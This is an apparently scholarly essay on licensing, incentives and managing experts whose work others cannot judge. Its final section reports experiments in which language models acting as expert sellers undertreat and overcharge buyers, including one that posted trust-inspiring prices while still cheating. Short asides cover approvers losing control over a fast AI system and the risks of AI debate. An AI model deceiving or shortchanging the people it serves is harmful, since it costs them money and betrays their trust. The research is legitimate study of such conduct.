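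Twenty-two states introduced licences for midwives during those years. Anderson and colleagues compared how maternal deaths changed in states with and without a licensing law, using 1,296 yearly state records. On average, about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 births. Licensing reduced deaths by 7% to 8%. If midwives attended 40% of births, as they did before the First World War, and only their patients benefited, those patients' risk of dying fell by about 18%.

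Maternal deaths had not been falling faster in these states before the laws passed, as they might have been if the laws had merely coincided with improving hygiene. Deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced, did not change noticeably when the laws came in.

The states set very different requirements for midwives. Eight of the 18 states with records from before and after the law required only basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, and maternal deaths there fell by about 5%. States that required an examination saw no larger fall. The fall seemed larger where midwives had to graduate from a school of midwifery, but that difference could be due to chance.

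These results suggest that licensing worked more by teaching midwives than by testing them. The instruction focused on cleanliness, leaving a normal birth alone and calling a doctor when something went wrong. Deaths from childbed fever, an infection that attendants often carried from one mother to another, fell by about 8%, and deaths from other causes fell by about 7%.

A midwife had nothing to gain from infecting a mother, so the laws dealt mainly with ignorance. The laws' success therefore doesn't show that a licence would restrain a mechanic who profits from needless repairs. Doctors campaigned for the laws, but they were not neutral judges of quality. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether, although studies at the time found that more mothers died in the care of doctors than in the care of trained midwives.

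Recent midwifery laws have had less visible effects on health. Kiser (2024) used birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began to license midwives without nursing qualifications. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, but she found little evidence of change in the health of mothers or babies. These laws gave women a wider choice of midwife, whereas the early ones had restricted a trade open to everyone.

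### Higher prices without better ratings

Farronato and colleagues studied licensing on an American website where customers request home repairs and professionals reply with quotes. A professional who uploads a licence gets a badge on his profile once the website has checked it, usually after about six days. The length of the delay is more or less random, so the researchers could compare his chances of being hired just before and just after the badge appeared. They found no significant change. A professional's first customer review, by contrast, immediately made customers more likely to hire him.

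Customers may assume that everyone on the website has a licence. But in a separate survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1% mentioned licensing among their three main reasons for choosing a professional. Only 61% were sure that the person they hired had a licence, and most of those had found out when they signed the contract. The version that Farronato and colleagues published in 2024 adds some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

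Licensing could still improve experts' work even if customers never look at the licence. To test this, Farronato and colleagues used more than 900,000 requests to compare the same occupations in states with looser and stricter requirements. The average requirements were roughly those for pest controllers in Oregon, who must be at least 18, pay $206 and pass two exams. Requirements one standard deviation stricter were roughly those for plumbers in Rhode Island, who must be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams, attend five hours of classes and have five years of experience.

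A difference of that size meant 2.2% fewer quotes per job and 3.2% higher prices. Customers were no more likely to give a five-star rating or to use the website again.

Customer reviews may not show whether the work was safer, because a customer may not discover a dangerous connection behind the wall until long after writing her review, if she ever does. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their data might not reveal very rare but serious mistakes. They also left out states with no licensing rules for an occupation, so they measured the effect of making licensing stricter, not of introducing it. The midwife laws may have done more good partly because there were no rules before them, and a first lesson in hygiene probably prevents more deaths than an extra year of training.

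Studies with more objective measures of quality have often found no benefit from stricter rules either. Anderson and colleagues describe one by Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), who compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits who grew up in states with strict rules for dentists did not have healthier teeth than the others, but there was some evidence that basic dental care cost more in those states.

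Looser licensing rules provide another test. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, can do some of a doctor's work, and American states differ in how much they may do alone. Anderson and colleagues report a 2016 study by Kleiner and colleagues, which found that check-ups for healthy children cost more where nurse practitioners could not prescribe controlled drugs. Infant mortality did not differ, but few infants die for lack of such a prescription, so it would hardly reveal a moderate difference in the quality of care. Farronato and colleagues cite two other studies in which greater independence for nurses improved quality, but "quality" there meant easier access to care. The evidence for wider powers is therefore stronger on price and access than on whether nurses choose the right treatment.

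Customers seem to value licensed work more, and Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimate that the added value offsets 80% of the increase in prices. Workers recover only 60% of the cost of the required training through higher wages, and licensing destroys about 12% of the value an occupation creates for workers and customers together. The estimate relies on what customers are willing to pay, which may be a poor guide when they can't judge the work. The effects looked better in occupations that more states license, perhaps because states tend to license the occupations where licensing does the most good.

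### What an examination cannot test

A licensing examination shows what someone can do while the examiners are watching. Svorny points out that it cannot screen out people who will later cheat their customers. A dishonest mechanic has an incentive to find the leak correctly in the examination, and he can later use the same knowledge to make a needless cooler sound necessary. The Swiss dentists who recommended drilling a harmless spot of decay were also trained professionals. Approving an AI system on its test results has the same limit.

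*The Costs and Benefits of Occupational Regulation* (Cox and Foster, 1990) lists the professional's dual role in diagnosing and treating among the reasons for regulation. But a licence does not separate the two roles, and it can make separating them harder. If only licensed experts may give a diagnosis, the customer has fewer independent people to ask.

Honesty after the examination therefore depends on the risk of losing the licence. Oshel and Steinbrook counted how often American medical boards revoked, suspended or restricted a licence, or took similar action, in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report published by the consumer group Public Citizen in 2024. The average was 0.81 serious actions a year for every 1,000 doctors. Ohio's board took 1.82 and neighbouring Indiana's took 0.17, about an elevenfold difference. The quality of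 doctors in the two states is unlikely to differ that much, so most of the gap probably comes from the boards. One of Pennsylvania's two boards, which licenses almost 56,000 doctors, reported 30 serious actions in 2021 and none in 2023.

A low rate of discipline could also mean that few doctors deserve it, but the average rate is too low to deter many who do. Suppose that one doctor in ten regularly sells needless treatment, that a licence is worth $2 million, and that boards discipline nobody else. Such a doctor would face a 0.81% risk of serious action each year. Even if every serious action took away the licence, his expected loss would be about $16,000 a year, and he could easily earn more than that from needless operations.

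His actual risk is smaller, because boards mostly punish other things. According to a 1986 government report cited by Svorny, most disciplinary actions against American doctors were for improper prescribing or for the doctors' own abuse of alcohol or drugs. In Antwerp in the 1980s, the bar association most often punished lawyers for conduct such as drunk driving, unpaid debts and failing to give it information. A board can establish these offences without deciding whether a client needed the service she bought.

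Boards also can't act against a bad doctor until they hear about him, and they rely mainly on his colleagues to report him. DesRoches, Rao and others surveyed American doctors in 2009 about colleagues who were incompetent or impaired, for example by alcoholism (*Physicians’ Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*). Of the 1,891 who replied, 64% agreed that doctors should report such colleagues, according to Healio's *Physician incompetency found under-reported by colleagues* (2012).

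About 17% of the doctors surveyed had come across an impaired or incompetent colleague in the previous three years, and 67% of those had reported the case, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Small-practice physicians among most reluctant to report impaired, incompetent colleagues*. Doctors in small practices were less likely to report than those in hospitals and medical schools. The most common reasons for not reporting were the belief that somebody else was dealing with the problem, the belief that a report would achieve nothing, and fear of retribution. NEJM Clinician cautions that incompetence is not always clear-cut, so some doctors may have stayed silent because they were unsure whether a colleague was incompetent.

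These figures come from doctors' own accounts, which may be too favourable. They also concern colleagues whose problems were noticeable. Colleagues may not notice when a doctor competently performs unnecessary operations, since they would have to examine the patients themselves to find out.

### Certificates instead of licences

A certificate shows customers that an expert has met a standard, but it doesn't stop anyone else from practising. Svorny reports that economists have long preferred certificates to licences because customers who want cheaper work can still buy it. In the table, patients who could recognise certified doctors would pay them more than other doctors, so the excellent doctors would have a reason to stay without banning the rest. Leland himself preferred certification for this reason.

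Svorny objects that certification gives an expert less to lose than licensing does. Uncertified rivals keep prices down, and a dishonest expert who loses his certificate can carry on working. He will fear losing it only if customers pay more for certified work.

Like a certificate, the badge on the home-repair website was optional, but displaying it did not help professionals get hired. If customers ignored certificates too, certificates would neither inform them nor discipline experts. But customers might pay more attention to a certificate if they knew that no law kept unqualified people out.

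Certificates also don't protect people who have no say in the choice of expert. A homeowner who knowingly hires a cheap, uncertified electrician puts the neighbours at risk of fire as well. A licensing law can protect them by banning uncertified electricians from doing the work, unless the homeowner then does the wiring himself.

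## Managing specialists whose work the manager could not do

A licence shows that a specialist once passed an examination, but his employer also needs to know whether he is doing good work now. A hospital administrator without medical training has to decide which surgeons to promote, and the owner of a chain of garages may never have repaired a car. A manager has some advantages over a customer. She deals with the same specialist for years, decides what he works on, and can compare him with his colleagues and make him record what he does.

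### Results, methods and shared values

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) sorts jobs by whether the manager can measure the output and whether she understands how the work produces it. These two factors determine what she can usefully watch.

| | She understands the process | She does not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| She can measure the output | Watch the work or the results (the Apollo moon programme) | Watch the results (a fashion boutique) |
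| She cannot measure the output | Watch the work (a tin-can factory) | Select people carefully and rely on shared values (a research laboratory) |

If every worker and machine in a tin-can factory follows the right steps, the manager knows the cans are good without inspecting them. A boutique owner can't write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but she can count how many each buyer had to mark down. The Apollo managers could have judged the programme by whether the capsule came back, but a single failure would have been so serious that they had hundreds of controllers watch every step instead.

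The head of a research laboratory cannot judge researchers by the steps they take, because nobody knows which steps lead to a discovery, or by their results, because people may take fifty years to appreciate one. Ouchi predicts that the laboratory will recruit a few people whose long training has taught them to care about the right things, and then maintain those values through rituals such as seminars, conferences and journal articles. Hospitals also rely on shared values, because so much of the work is ambiguous and done in teams that a manager can hardly tell what each person contributed. Doctors and nurses train for years in values as well as skills before they qualify.

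Ouchi doesn't discuss law firms, but many of them also rely on selection. They hire from a few law schools, watch junior lawyers for years and then let the partners vote on whom to admit. The partners can count the hours a junior bills, but a high figure may mean he is diligent or slow. They can also read and judge his work, which an office manager without legal training could not do. In law firms and hospitals, then, colleagues do part of the judging that the manager can't.

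Selection can greatly reduce the need for supervision. At a parts distributor that Ouchi worked with, about 150 of the warehouse's 1,400 employees were managers, who watched the others and checked their output. But a group that runs on shared values needs members who stay, since newcomers take years to absorb those values. Such a group also corrects itself slowly, so it can go far off course before anyone notices, and it restrains only the conduct its members disapprove of.

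Ouchi's article argues from examples. It explains why laboratories rely on ritual, but it doesn't test whether they would do worse with crude measurements.

### Paying for what the manager can count

Most jobs combine work that a manager can measure with work that she can't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how rewarding only the measurable part can backfire. Its leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher paid this way may neglect those qualities. She may also make the scores unreliable by cheating. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

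Suppose a hospital's computer specialist answers staff requests and protects the system from intruders. His manager can count the requests he answers but cannot judge how well he protects the system. Both jobs are essential, so let the value of his week be the hours he spends on one multiplied by the hours he spends on the other. He is willing to work 40 hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how he divides them. If the manager asks him to split his time equally, the value is 20 × 20, or 400. If she adds a bonus for each request, he works 50 hours but spends them all on requests, so the value is 50 × 0, or 0.

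Holmstrom and Milgrom study simple contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a share of measured output. They prove that in a case like this, the best such contract pays only the fixed sum. This holds even if the specialist doesn't mind risk, so the problem differs from the usual trade-off between incentives and risk.

The result depends on the specialist doing some of the unmeasured work for a fixed salary. If he would do nothing without a bonus, a salary won't help. It also depends on the two tasks competing for his time. If answering requests showed him where the system was weak, and so made it easier to protect, a bonus for requests would do less harm and might do some good.

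The theory may explain why home builders' contracts seldom penalise delay, although delays are common and unpleasant. A builder hurrying to avoid a penalty can save time on details that the homeowner cannot specify or check. Buyers of commercial buildings can specify quality more easily, and their contracts often include such penalties. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would cancel the deadline.

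A manager can also change the jobs instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that she should put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. The hospital could pay one person a bonus for answering requests and another a salary for security. The manager still couldn't tell whether the security specialist was any good, but he would no longer earn more by neglecting security to answer requests.

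### Agreeing with the boss

When a manager cannot measure a specialist's work, she may judge his report by whether it seems right to her. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that this gives the specialist a reason to tell her what she already thinks.

Suppose a manager asks an engineer how many more years a boiler will last. The manager's rough impression is 20 years, and the engineer's inspection suggests 12. Nobody will know the truth until long after his bonus is due, so she pays him more the closer his answer comes to her impression. If he doesn't know what she thinks, his inspection is his best guide to her impression, so the scheme gives him a reason to inspect carefully. But if he finds out that she thinks 20, he will report 20 even though his inspection suggests 12.

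If her impressions are typically wrong by 6 years and his inspections by 2, and their errors are independent, his inspection should get nine times the weight of her impression. With an honest report, she would estimate 12.8 years. Instead she settles on 20 and believes that an expert has confirmed it. If she realizes that he is repeating her own impression, she learns nothing from the report.

One remedy is for the manager to hide her opinion until the specialist has given his, just as Elmore recommends hiding the first diagnosis from a second pathologist. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known. The blog's explanation is that their own bosses will think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with her. That is speculation, but it suggests that a manager may find it harder to hide her opinion than it sounds.

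Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest, although an engineer on a fixed salary then has less reason to inspect the boiler. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that the firm doesn't have to choose, because a well-designed contract can get the engineer both to make the effort and to report truthfully. The dispute is about what is possible in a model, so it doesn't settle whether an ordinary firm could write such a contract.

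A manager can't simply trust specialists who contradict her, either. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that when only the specialist knows how good his information is, he may defy an instruction in order to look competent.

### Who really decides

A manager can keep the right to make every decision and still make very few of them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. Giving a subordinate more real authority encourages his initiative but reduces his superior's control.

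Suppose a hospital director has to approve every equipment purchase. A product chosen blindly would probably be worse than the old machine, so somebody has to study the market first. If the director studies it, she picks a product worth 10 to her. If only her specialist does, she approves his favourite, which is worth 10 to him but only 7 to her. If neither does, they keep the old machine and both get 0.

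The specialist knows how many purchases the manager studies, but not which ones. His research matters only for purchases she hasn't studied, so the more she studies, the less he does. Suppose that studying a share *e* of purchases costs him 5*e*² per purchase, so additional research becomes increasingly expensive. The share he studies will then equal the share she doesn't study.

| Purchases the director studies | Purchases the specialist studies | Her choice prevails | His choice prevails | They keep the old machine | Average value to her |
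|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 64% | 16% | 6.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.8 |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 4% | 16% | 8.3 |

In this example, a director who studies a fifth of the purchases signs every order, but the specialist effectively decides nearly two thirds of them. She is worse off than if she had studied none, even ignoring the time she spends, because the specialist prepares less when he expects her to overrule him. Checking makes her better off only if she studies more than 57% of the purchases.

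That threshold depends on how closely their interests align. If his favourites were worth less than 5 to her, even a little checking would leave her better off. But a director who knows nothing about the equipment may not know how much his favourites are worth to her, so she can't tell whether a little checking would help.

Aghion and Tirole also examine how overload and urgency affect a subordinate's real authority. A busy director with many urgent orders will study fewer of them and approve more on the specialist's word. People who approve the proposals of a fast AI system could lose control in the same way without giving up any formal right.

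### Ranking specialists against one another

A manager who cannot judge how good a legal brief is may still be able to tell which of two is better. A tournament pays people by rank, so the manager needs to make only that comparison. Many promotions work this way, including the choice of partners in a law firm.

In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen worked out how strong an incentive a tournament provides. In their model, two equally able people compete for a larger and a smaller prize. Each contestant's score is effort plus a random error, and the higher score wins the larger prize.

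A little extra effort matters only if the contest is close enough for it to change the winner. When both contestants work equally hard, the chance of this depends on how often their errors nearly cancel out. Let *g*(0) be the density of the difference between the two errors at zero, which is the increase in a contestant's chance of winning for each extra unit of effort. He will add effort until the cost of one more unit equals what it brings him:

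marginal cost of effort = prize gap × *g*(0).

Suppose the winner gets $10,000 more than the loser. If the difference between the errors follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, *g*(0) is about 0.02, so an extra point of effort raises a contestant's expected pay by about $200. If each point costs $10 more than the one before, both contestants stop at 20 points.

Now suppose that a less competent judge makes errors four times as large. The standard deviation is 80, *g*(0) falls to 0.005, and an extra point is worth only $50. The incentive is a quarter of what it was, and both contestants stop at 5 points. The manager could restore the original effort by raising the prize gap to $40,000, so she can in principle make up for poor judgement with money. (These figures treat all the error as the judge's. If luck in the work itself adds some of it, a worse judge weakens the incentive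 by less.)

The formula also fails when the judge is too accurate. With a standard deviation of 5, it implies that each contestant will put in 80 points, at a total cost to him of $32,000. The prize gap is only $10,000, so he would do better to give up.

Tournaments do have an advantage that is especially useful to an ignorant manager. She doesn't need to know how hard this year's cases were if they were equally hard for both lawyers, because the difficulty lowers both scores and leaves the ranking unchanged. Being too harsh on everyone doesn't change the ranking either. Only errors that favour one contestant over the other weaken the incentive.

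### Sabotage, collusion and showmanship

Because only the difference between the scores matters, taking a point off a rival is worth as much as earning one, which is $200 in the example. If a contestant can spoil a colleague's work, withhold information from him or disparage him to the manager with less effort than honest work takes, he has a reason to do that first.

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants prepared letters and envelopes for pay. In some sessions they also counted and rated one another's output. Competing for a prize raised effort when contestants could not sabotage each other. When they judged each other's work, they gave unfairly low reports, and people worked less because they expected to receive such reports themselves. A manager who can't judge a specialist's work will be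 tempted to ask the specialist's colleagues, but they may underrate it if they are competing with him for the same prize.

Contestants can also agree to put in less effort. In the example, each spends $2,000 on effort and has an even chance of winning. If both did nothing, each would save the $2,000 and still have an even chance. But either could then raise their chance of winning by working a little, so the agreement holds only if they can watch or trust each other.

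Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul reported this pattern on a British fruit farm in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005). The farm at first paid pickers less per kilogram when the average picker in the field was more productive, so anyone who worked hard reduced everybody's rate. When it changed to an ordinary piece rate, productivity rose by at least 50%. Under the old scheme, pickers had held back more when they worked beside friends, but only when they could see one another. This suggests that they held back because they could monitor each other, since simple kindness to friends should have made them hold back out of sight too. The farm paid people relative to an average, not by rank, but both schemes tempt workers to hold back together.

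A farmer can weigh the fruit, but when a manager judges by impression, a contestant may find it easier to impress her than to do better work. If an hour spent polishing a report raises his score by three points and an hour of analysis raises it by two, a tournament gives him a reason to polish, and a larger prize leads him to polish more. Debates between AI systems carry the same risk, because the judge who picks the winner knows less than the debaters.

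*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that a specialist may tailor his recommendation to a manager's expectations even if they have the same preferences between projects. They differ only in that he values doing nothing less than she does. Suppose doing nothing is worth 5 to her, and she expects a scanner to be worth 7 on average when he recommends it, but software only 4 when he recommends that. This time, he knows that the software is worth 8 and the scanner 6. She would reject the software if he recommended it, so he recommends the scanner, and they both end up with the worse project.

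The judge may also play favourites. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that firms respond by making pay depend less on performance and by using bureaucratic rules to allocate rewards, even though the rules are inefficient. Rules such as promotion by seniority can therefore be a sensible defence against a supervisor's bias. A committee of judges would reduce the influence of any one member's favourites and opinions, as long as the other members don't share them. Cummins and Nyman (2013), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, study contests in which the competitors have a reason to conform.

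### Bosses who could do the job

A simpler remedy is to choose a manager who knows the work. In Ouchi's terms, she understands the process and can watch it. Her opinion is also a better standard for judging the specialist's work. If her impression of the boiler were as accurate as the engineer's inspection, both would deserve equal weight, and paying him to agree with her would do less harm.

In *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011), Amanda Goodall compared hospitals led by doctors with hospitals led by other managers. She used a magazine's ranking of the 100 best American hospitals in each of three specialties. Quality scores were about 25% higher at the hospitals led by doctors.

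This could be because doctors run hospitals better, but it could also be because the best hospitals choose doctors. Suppose 50 hospitals score 80 and another 50 score 60, whoever leads them. If 35 of the better hospitals but only 15 of the others appoint a doctor, doctor-led hospitals will average 74 and the rest 66, even though the doctors made no difference. Prestigious hospitals may well find it easier to attract an eminent doctor. The magazine's scores also drew partly on hospitals' reputation among specialists, who may think better of a hospital led by one of their own.

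Sport provides better records of results because nobody disputes who won a game, which removes the worry about reputation. Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald studied about 15,000 American professional basketball games in *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, also from 2011. Coaches who had been outstanding players won more often, roughly twenty years after their best seasons as players. But good teams may prefer famous coaches, and good players may want to play for them. Outstanding players may also be unusually determined people who would have succeeded as coaches even if they had played less well.

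In *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017), Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Oswald used surveys of about 35,000 employees in the United States and Britain to examine whether the boss could do the employee's job, whether he had worked his way up in the firm, and how competent the employee thought he was. Employees with competent bosses were much more satisfied with their jobs. The link also appeared when people stayed in the same job but their boss's competence changed, so it doesn't merely reflect cheerful people rating everyone highly. But someone who starts to enjoy his job for another reason may also start to rate his boss more highly.

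Workers' satisfaction also doesn't show that their work is good. A mechanic who pads his bills might be happier with a boss who couldn't catch him. Together, the studies make it plausible that expert bosses help, but bosses weren't assigned at random in any of them, so selection could explain some or all of the difference.

### A checklist in the garage

A manager who doesn't understand the work can use a checklist written by someone who does. In a garage, for example, an expert can list the steps of a thorough car inspection, and the manager then only has to make sure that the mechanics follow them. Jackson and Schneider (2015), in *Checklists and Worker Behaviour*, tested this at an American chain of 11 garages.

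Mechanics at three of the shops received a checklist of parts to inspect and had to hand in the completed forms. Each trial lasted about a month, except for a shorter second trial at one shop. The mechanics used the checklist on 30% of cars. Revenue per visit rose about 22% across all the cars they saw, relative to the change at the other eight shops. When the supervisor stopped collecting the forms, the mechanics stopped using them even though blank copies were still lying around, and revenue fell back to its old level.

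The three shops were the ones closest to the head office, so they were not a random sample. But before the trials, their revenue had not been rising faster than the other shops' revenue, and when Jackson and Schneider pretended that the trials had begun on other dates, they almost never found an increase as large. The monitored checklists probably caused the increase.

Mechanics gained little from the extra work. They worked about three and a half more hours a week and earned $15.84 an hour for that time, slightly less than their usual $16.23. The firm kept an extra $317 a week per mechanic after paying for labour and parts. This would explain why the mechanics gave up the checklists as soon as they could.

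The chain's records also show that raising mechanics' commission by one percentage point, from an average of 17.6%, increased revenue per visit by about 13%. The mechanics sold more expensive repairs, but did not work longer or make more repairs. The checklists led to about 12% more repairs per visit, with no such shift towards expensive work. A manager who saw only the revenue would have thought that both methods worked the same way.

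It is harder to tell whether the checklists improved the work, because revenue also rises when a garage sells unnecessary repairs. Several findings suggest that mechanics inspected the cars more thoroughly. They worked longer and often wrote detailed notes on the forms. They also replaced more of whichever parts came first on their version of the checklist, which were wipers and lights in one version and tyres in the other. Jackson and Schneider conclude that the lists reminded mechanics to check parts they would otherwise have skipped. These repairs are cheap, so they are not the obvious choice for a mechanic who wants to inflate a bill.

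But a mechanic who wanted to please the owner could also have started at the top of the list and declared the wipers worn, whether or not they were. The owner wanted to find more work to sell to people who came in for an oil change. An earlier version of the study, *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* (Jackson and Schneider, 2013), found that the checklists raised revenue more among mechanics with higher commissions. Those mechanics had more to gain both from finding real faults and from inventing them.

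Customers were as likely as before to return within six months, so the extra repairs didn't drive them away. But a customer who can't tell whether she needed new tyres has no reason to leave.

Medical researchers can check whether patients survive. Jackson and Schneider cite a 2009 study of eight hospitals in which complications and deaths fell by about 40% after surgeons began using a safety checklist. However, those hospitals had chosen to take part, and they trained their staff when they introduced the checklist. A 2014 study found no meaningful improvement after a Canadian government made surgical checklists compulsory. The checklists may do little by themselves, or surgeons who did not want to use them may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

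Researchers could easily test monitored checklists directly by sending cars with known faults, like those the German automobile club used, to garages with and without the checklists. If the checklists improve the work, mechanics who use them should find more of the planted faults without recommending more unnecessary repairs.

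## Language models in the role of the expert

Researchers can't observe a mechanic's goals, but they can put a language model in the mechanic's place, write a goal into its instructions, and see how it treats customers. Two studies have done this in the standard market, with four experts and four buyers. A solution is again worth 10, the treatments cost 2 and 6, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

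In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) studied one-round markets with only models, only people, or human buyers and model experts. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erlei and Meub then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyer and expert, in markets that lasted one round or 16. In both studies, the model expert had one of three goals or no stated goal. A selfish expert was to maximise its own earnings, a fair one to care only about fairness between itself and the buyer, and a generous one to maximise the two parties' total earnings.

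### Buyers who stay away

Erlei ran 40 markets between language models for each combination of rule and goal. Every buyer approached an expert under liability, but none did under verifiability or with no rule.

The buyers were right to avoid the selfish experts, which planned to undertreat them, but they also avoided generous experts that would have treated them honestly. Under verifiability, these generous experts posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave them the same mark-up on both treatments. At those prices, honest service would have earned a buyer 4 on average. The buyers could not see the expert's goal and apparently expected to get the cheaper treatment every time, which would have earned them only 1.

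People were more trusting. With no rule, 66% of about 300 human buyers approached a human expert. Roughly 30% of the human experts planned to cheat at least one of their four buyers, so most of this trust was justified. When the expert was a selfish model, only 44% to 50% of buyers approached it. The market produced 61% of the highest possible income with human experts and 37% to 38% with models. (This measure counts what buyers get for staying away, so it would be 27% if nobody traded. It is not comparable with the efficiency figures from the earlier laboratory markets.)

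Liability removed the difference. About 78% of buyers then approached the expert, and efficiency was about 84%, whether the expert was a human or a model. But without extra data, the model charged every buyer 8, which left each with 2. Human experts most often posted prices of 4 and 8, which would leave a buyer with 4 on average if the experts billed honestly.

In one version, Erlei gave the model 300 records of choices from the human market. Under verifiability, it then posted prices of 4 and 8, as many human experts had, and attracted as many buyers as they did. These prices have equal mark-ups, so the model had nothing to gain from cheating, but it still gave everyone the cheap treatment. A buyer who came earned 1 on average and would have earned more by staying away. Equal mark-ups reassured buyers because human experts with nothing to gain from cheating are often honest. The model may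 have posted them only because it was copying prices that had attracted buyers before.

### Letting buyers see the goal

Erlei also let about 300 human experts delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to the model. A large majority did so, and more delegated when they could choose the model's goal. About a fifth of those who delegated chose the fair goal, and the rest mostly chose the selfish or the generous one. A small majority picked a goal that took the buyer's earnings into account.

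The 610 buyers in this experiment always knew which experts had delegated, but only some of them could see the model's goal. The table gives the market's income as a share of the highest possible.

| The model's goal | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert, visible to buyers | 74% | 72% | 94% |
| Chosen by the expert, hidden | 52% | 52% | 83% |
| Always selfish, visible to buyers | 52% | 47% | 85% |
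| Always selfish, hidden | 51% | 56% | 91% |

Seeing the models' goals mattered so much to buyers because the selfish models had lower prices. With no rule, selfish models charged 3 for the cheap treatment and 5 for the expensive one, while generous models charged 4 and 8. A buyer who could see only the prices would prefer the selfish model, but it gave her the cheap treatment and charged 5, so she earned nothing on average. The generous model was mostly honest, which would earn her about 4. When the goals were hidden, 53% of buyers chose a selfish model and 20% a generous one. When buyers could see the goals, 11% chose a selfish model and 58% a generous one.

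Experts do not always gain from this openness. With no rule, they earned the most, 1.9 each, when all the models were selfish and buyers didn't know it. They earned 1.5 when they could choose the model's goal and buyers could see it. So experts have a reason to keep their models' goals secret unless a law requires disclosure. Under verifiability, however, choosing goals that buyers could see also earned experts the most.

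The experts did not know that buyers might see the goals, so the experiment can't show how they would try to exploit disclosure. At prices of 4 and 8, an expert who displayed the generous goal but ran a selfish model would attract many buyers and earn 6 from each by giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Erlei acknowledges that, without regulation, buyers would probably dismiss such disclosures as cheap talk.

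### Sixteen rounds of cheating

Erlei and Meub ran 600 single-round markets and found that GPT-5.1 buyers sometimes approached experts without liability, but often for the wrong reason. The buyers seem to have responded to the price level and not to the mark-ups. Under verifiability, experts with no stated goal asked on average for 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. The cheap treatment earns the expert more at those prices, so a buyer should expect to earn 1, but every buyer accepted. Selfish experts asked for 5 and 9, which give equal mark-ups, and every buyer refused. An honest expert at those prices would have earned a buyer 3 on average, but the refusal did buyers no harm because these experts planned to cheat anyway.

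When the same models met for 16 rounds, experts lowered their prices and most buyers began to trade after a few rounds, but the experts did not become honest. The table shows how many of the large problems they undertreated, alongside the results for students in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. Each combination of goal and rule had 15 markets.

| Expert | No rule | No rule, recognisable experts | Verifiability | Verifiability, recognisable experts |
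|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| Model, no stated goal | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Model, selfish | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Model, fair | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| Model, generous | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Low prices partly compensated buyers for the cheating. Under verifiability, buyers paid selfish experts less than 3 on average. At that price, even a buyer who always gets the cheap treatment should earn slightly more than 2, so trading was worthwhile. With no rule, buyers paid about 4. Most kept trading, although a buyer who always gets the cheap treatment should earn only about 1 at that price, which is less than she would get by not trading.

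The other goals also had drawbacks. Fair experts gave the expensive treatment for 25% to 39% of small problems, probably because it brings the two sides' earnings closer together, as it did for the envious students. Generous experts charged so little that, with no rule, they lost about 1 per round, and a company losing money this way would soon change the model's instructions.

Making experts recognisable had no consistent effect on income. Total income per round rose from 14.6 to 20.2 when experts had no stated goal, but fell from 15.2 to 9.8 when they were selfish. Worse treatment can't explain that fall, because the selfish experts undertreated every large problem in both cases. The buyers' earnings and the prices they paid imply that about 69% of the selfish experts' treatments worked when the experts were anonymous and 48% when they were recognisable. Since these experts solved only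 small problems, buyers must have had more small problems when experts were anonymous. Undertreatment rates are therefore better evidence than income, and they show that reputation helped only a little, mainly with experts that had no stated goal.

### The instructions and the model's own goal

In both studies, a model's instructions strongly influenced how it treated buyers. The studies are weaker evidence of how a model behaves when nobody has told it to be selfish. Even the experts with no stated goal were told to pretend to be a participant and find a strategy, and they seem to have been told that they had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. A model could take this as encouragement to pursue its own payoff aggressively. In the markets between models, the stakes were also only points, though Erlei's human participants received real money.

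The number of simulated markets also makes the evidence look broader than it is. In Erlei's markets between models, all 160 experts with a given goal and rule posted the same prices, because they were copies of one model with the same instructions. More runs can show that a pattern is stable for that model, but not that other models share it. Under verifiability, for example, experts with no stated goal asked for about 4 and 7 in both studies, but every GPT-5.1 buyer accepted these prices and every Claude buyer refused them.

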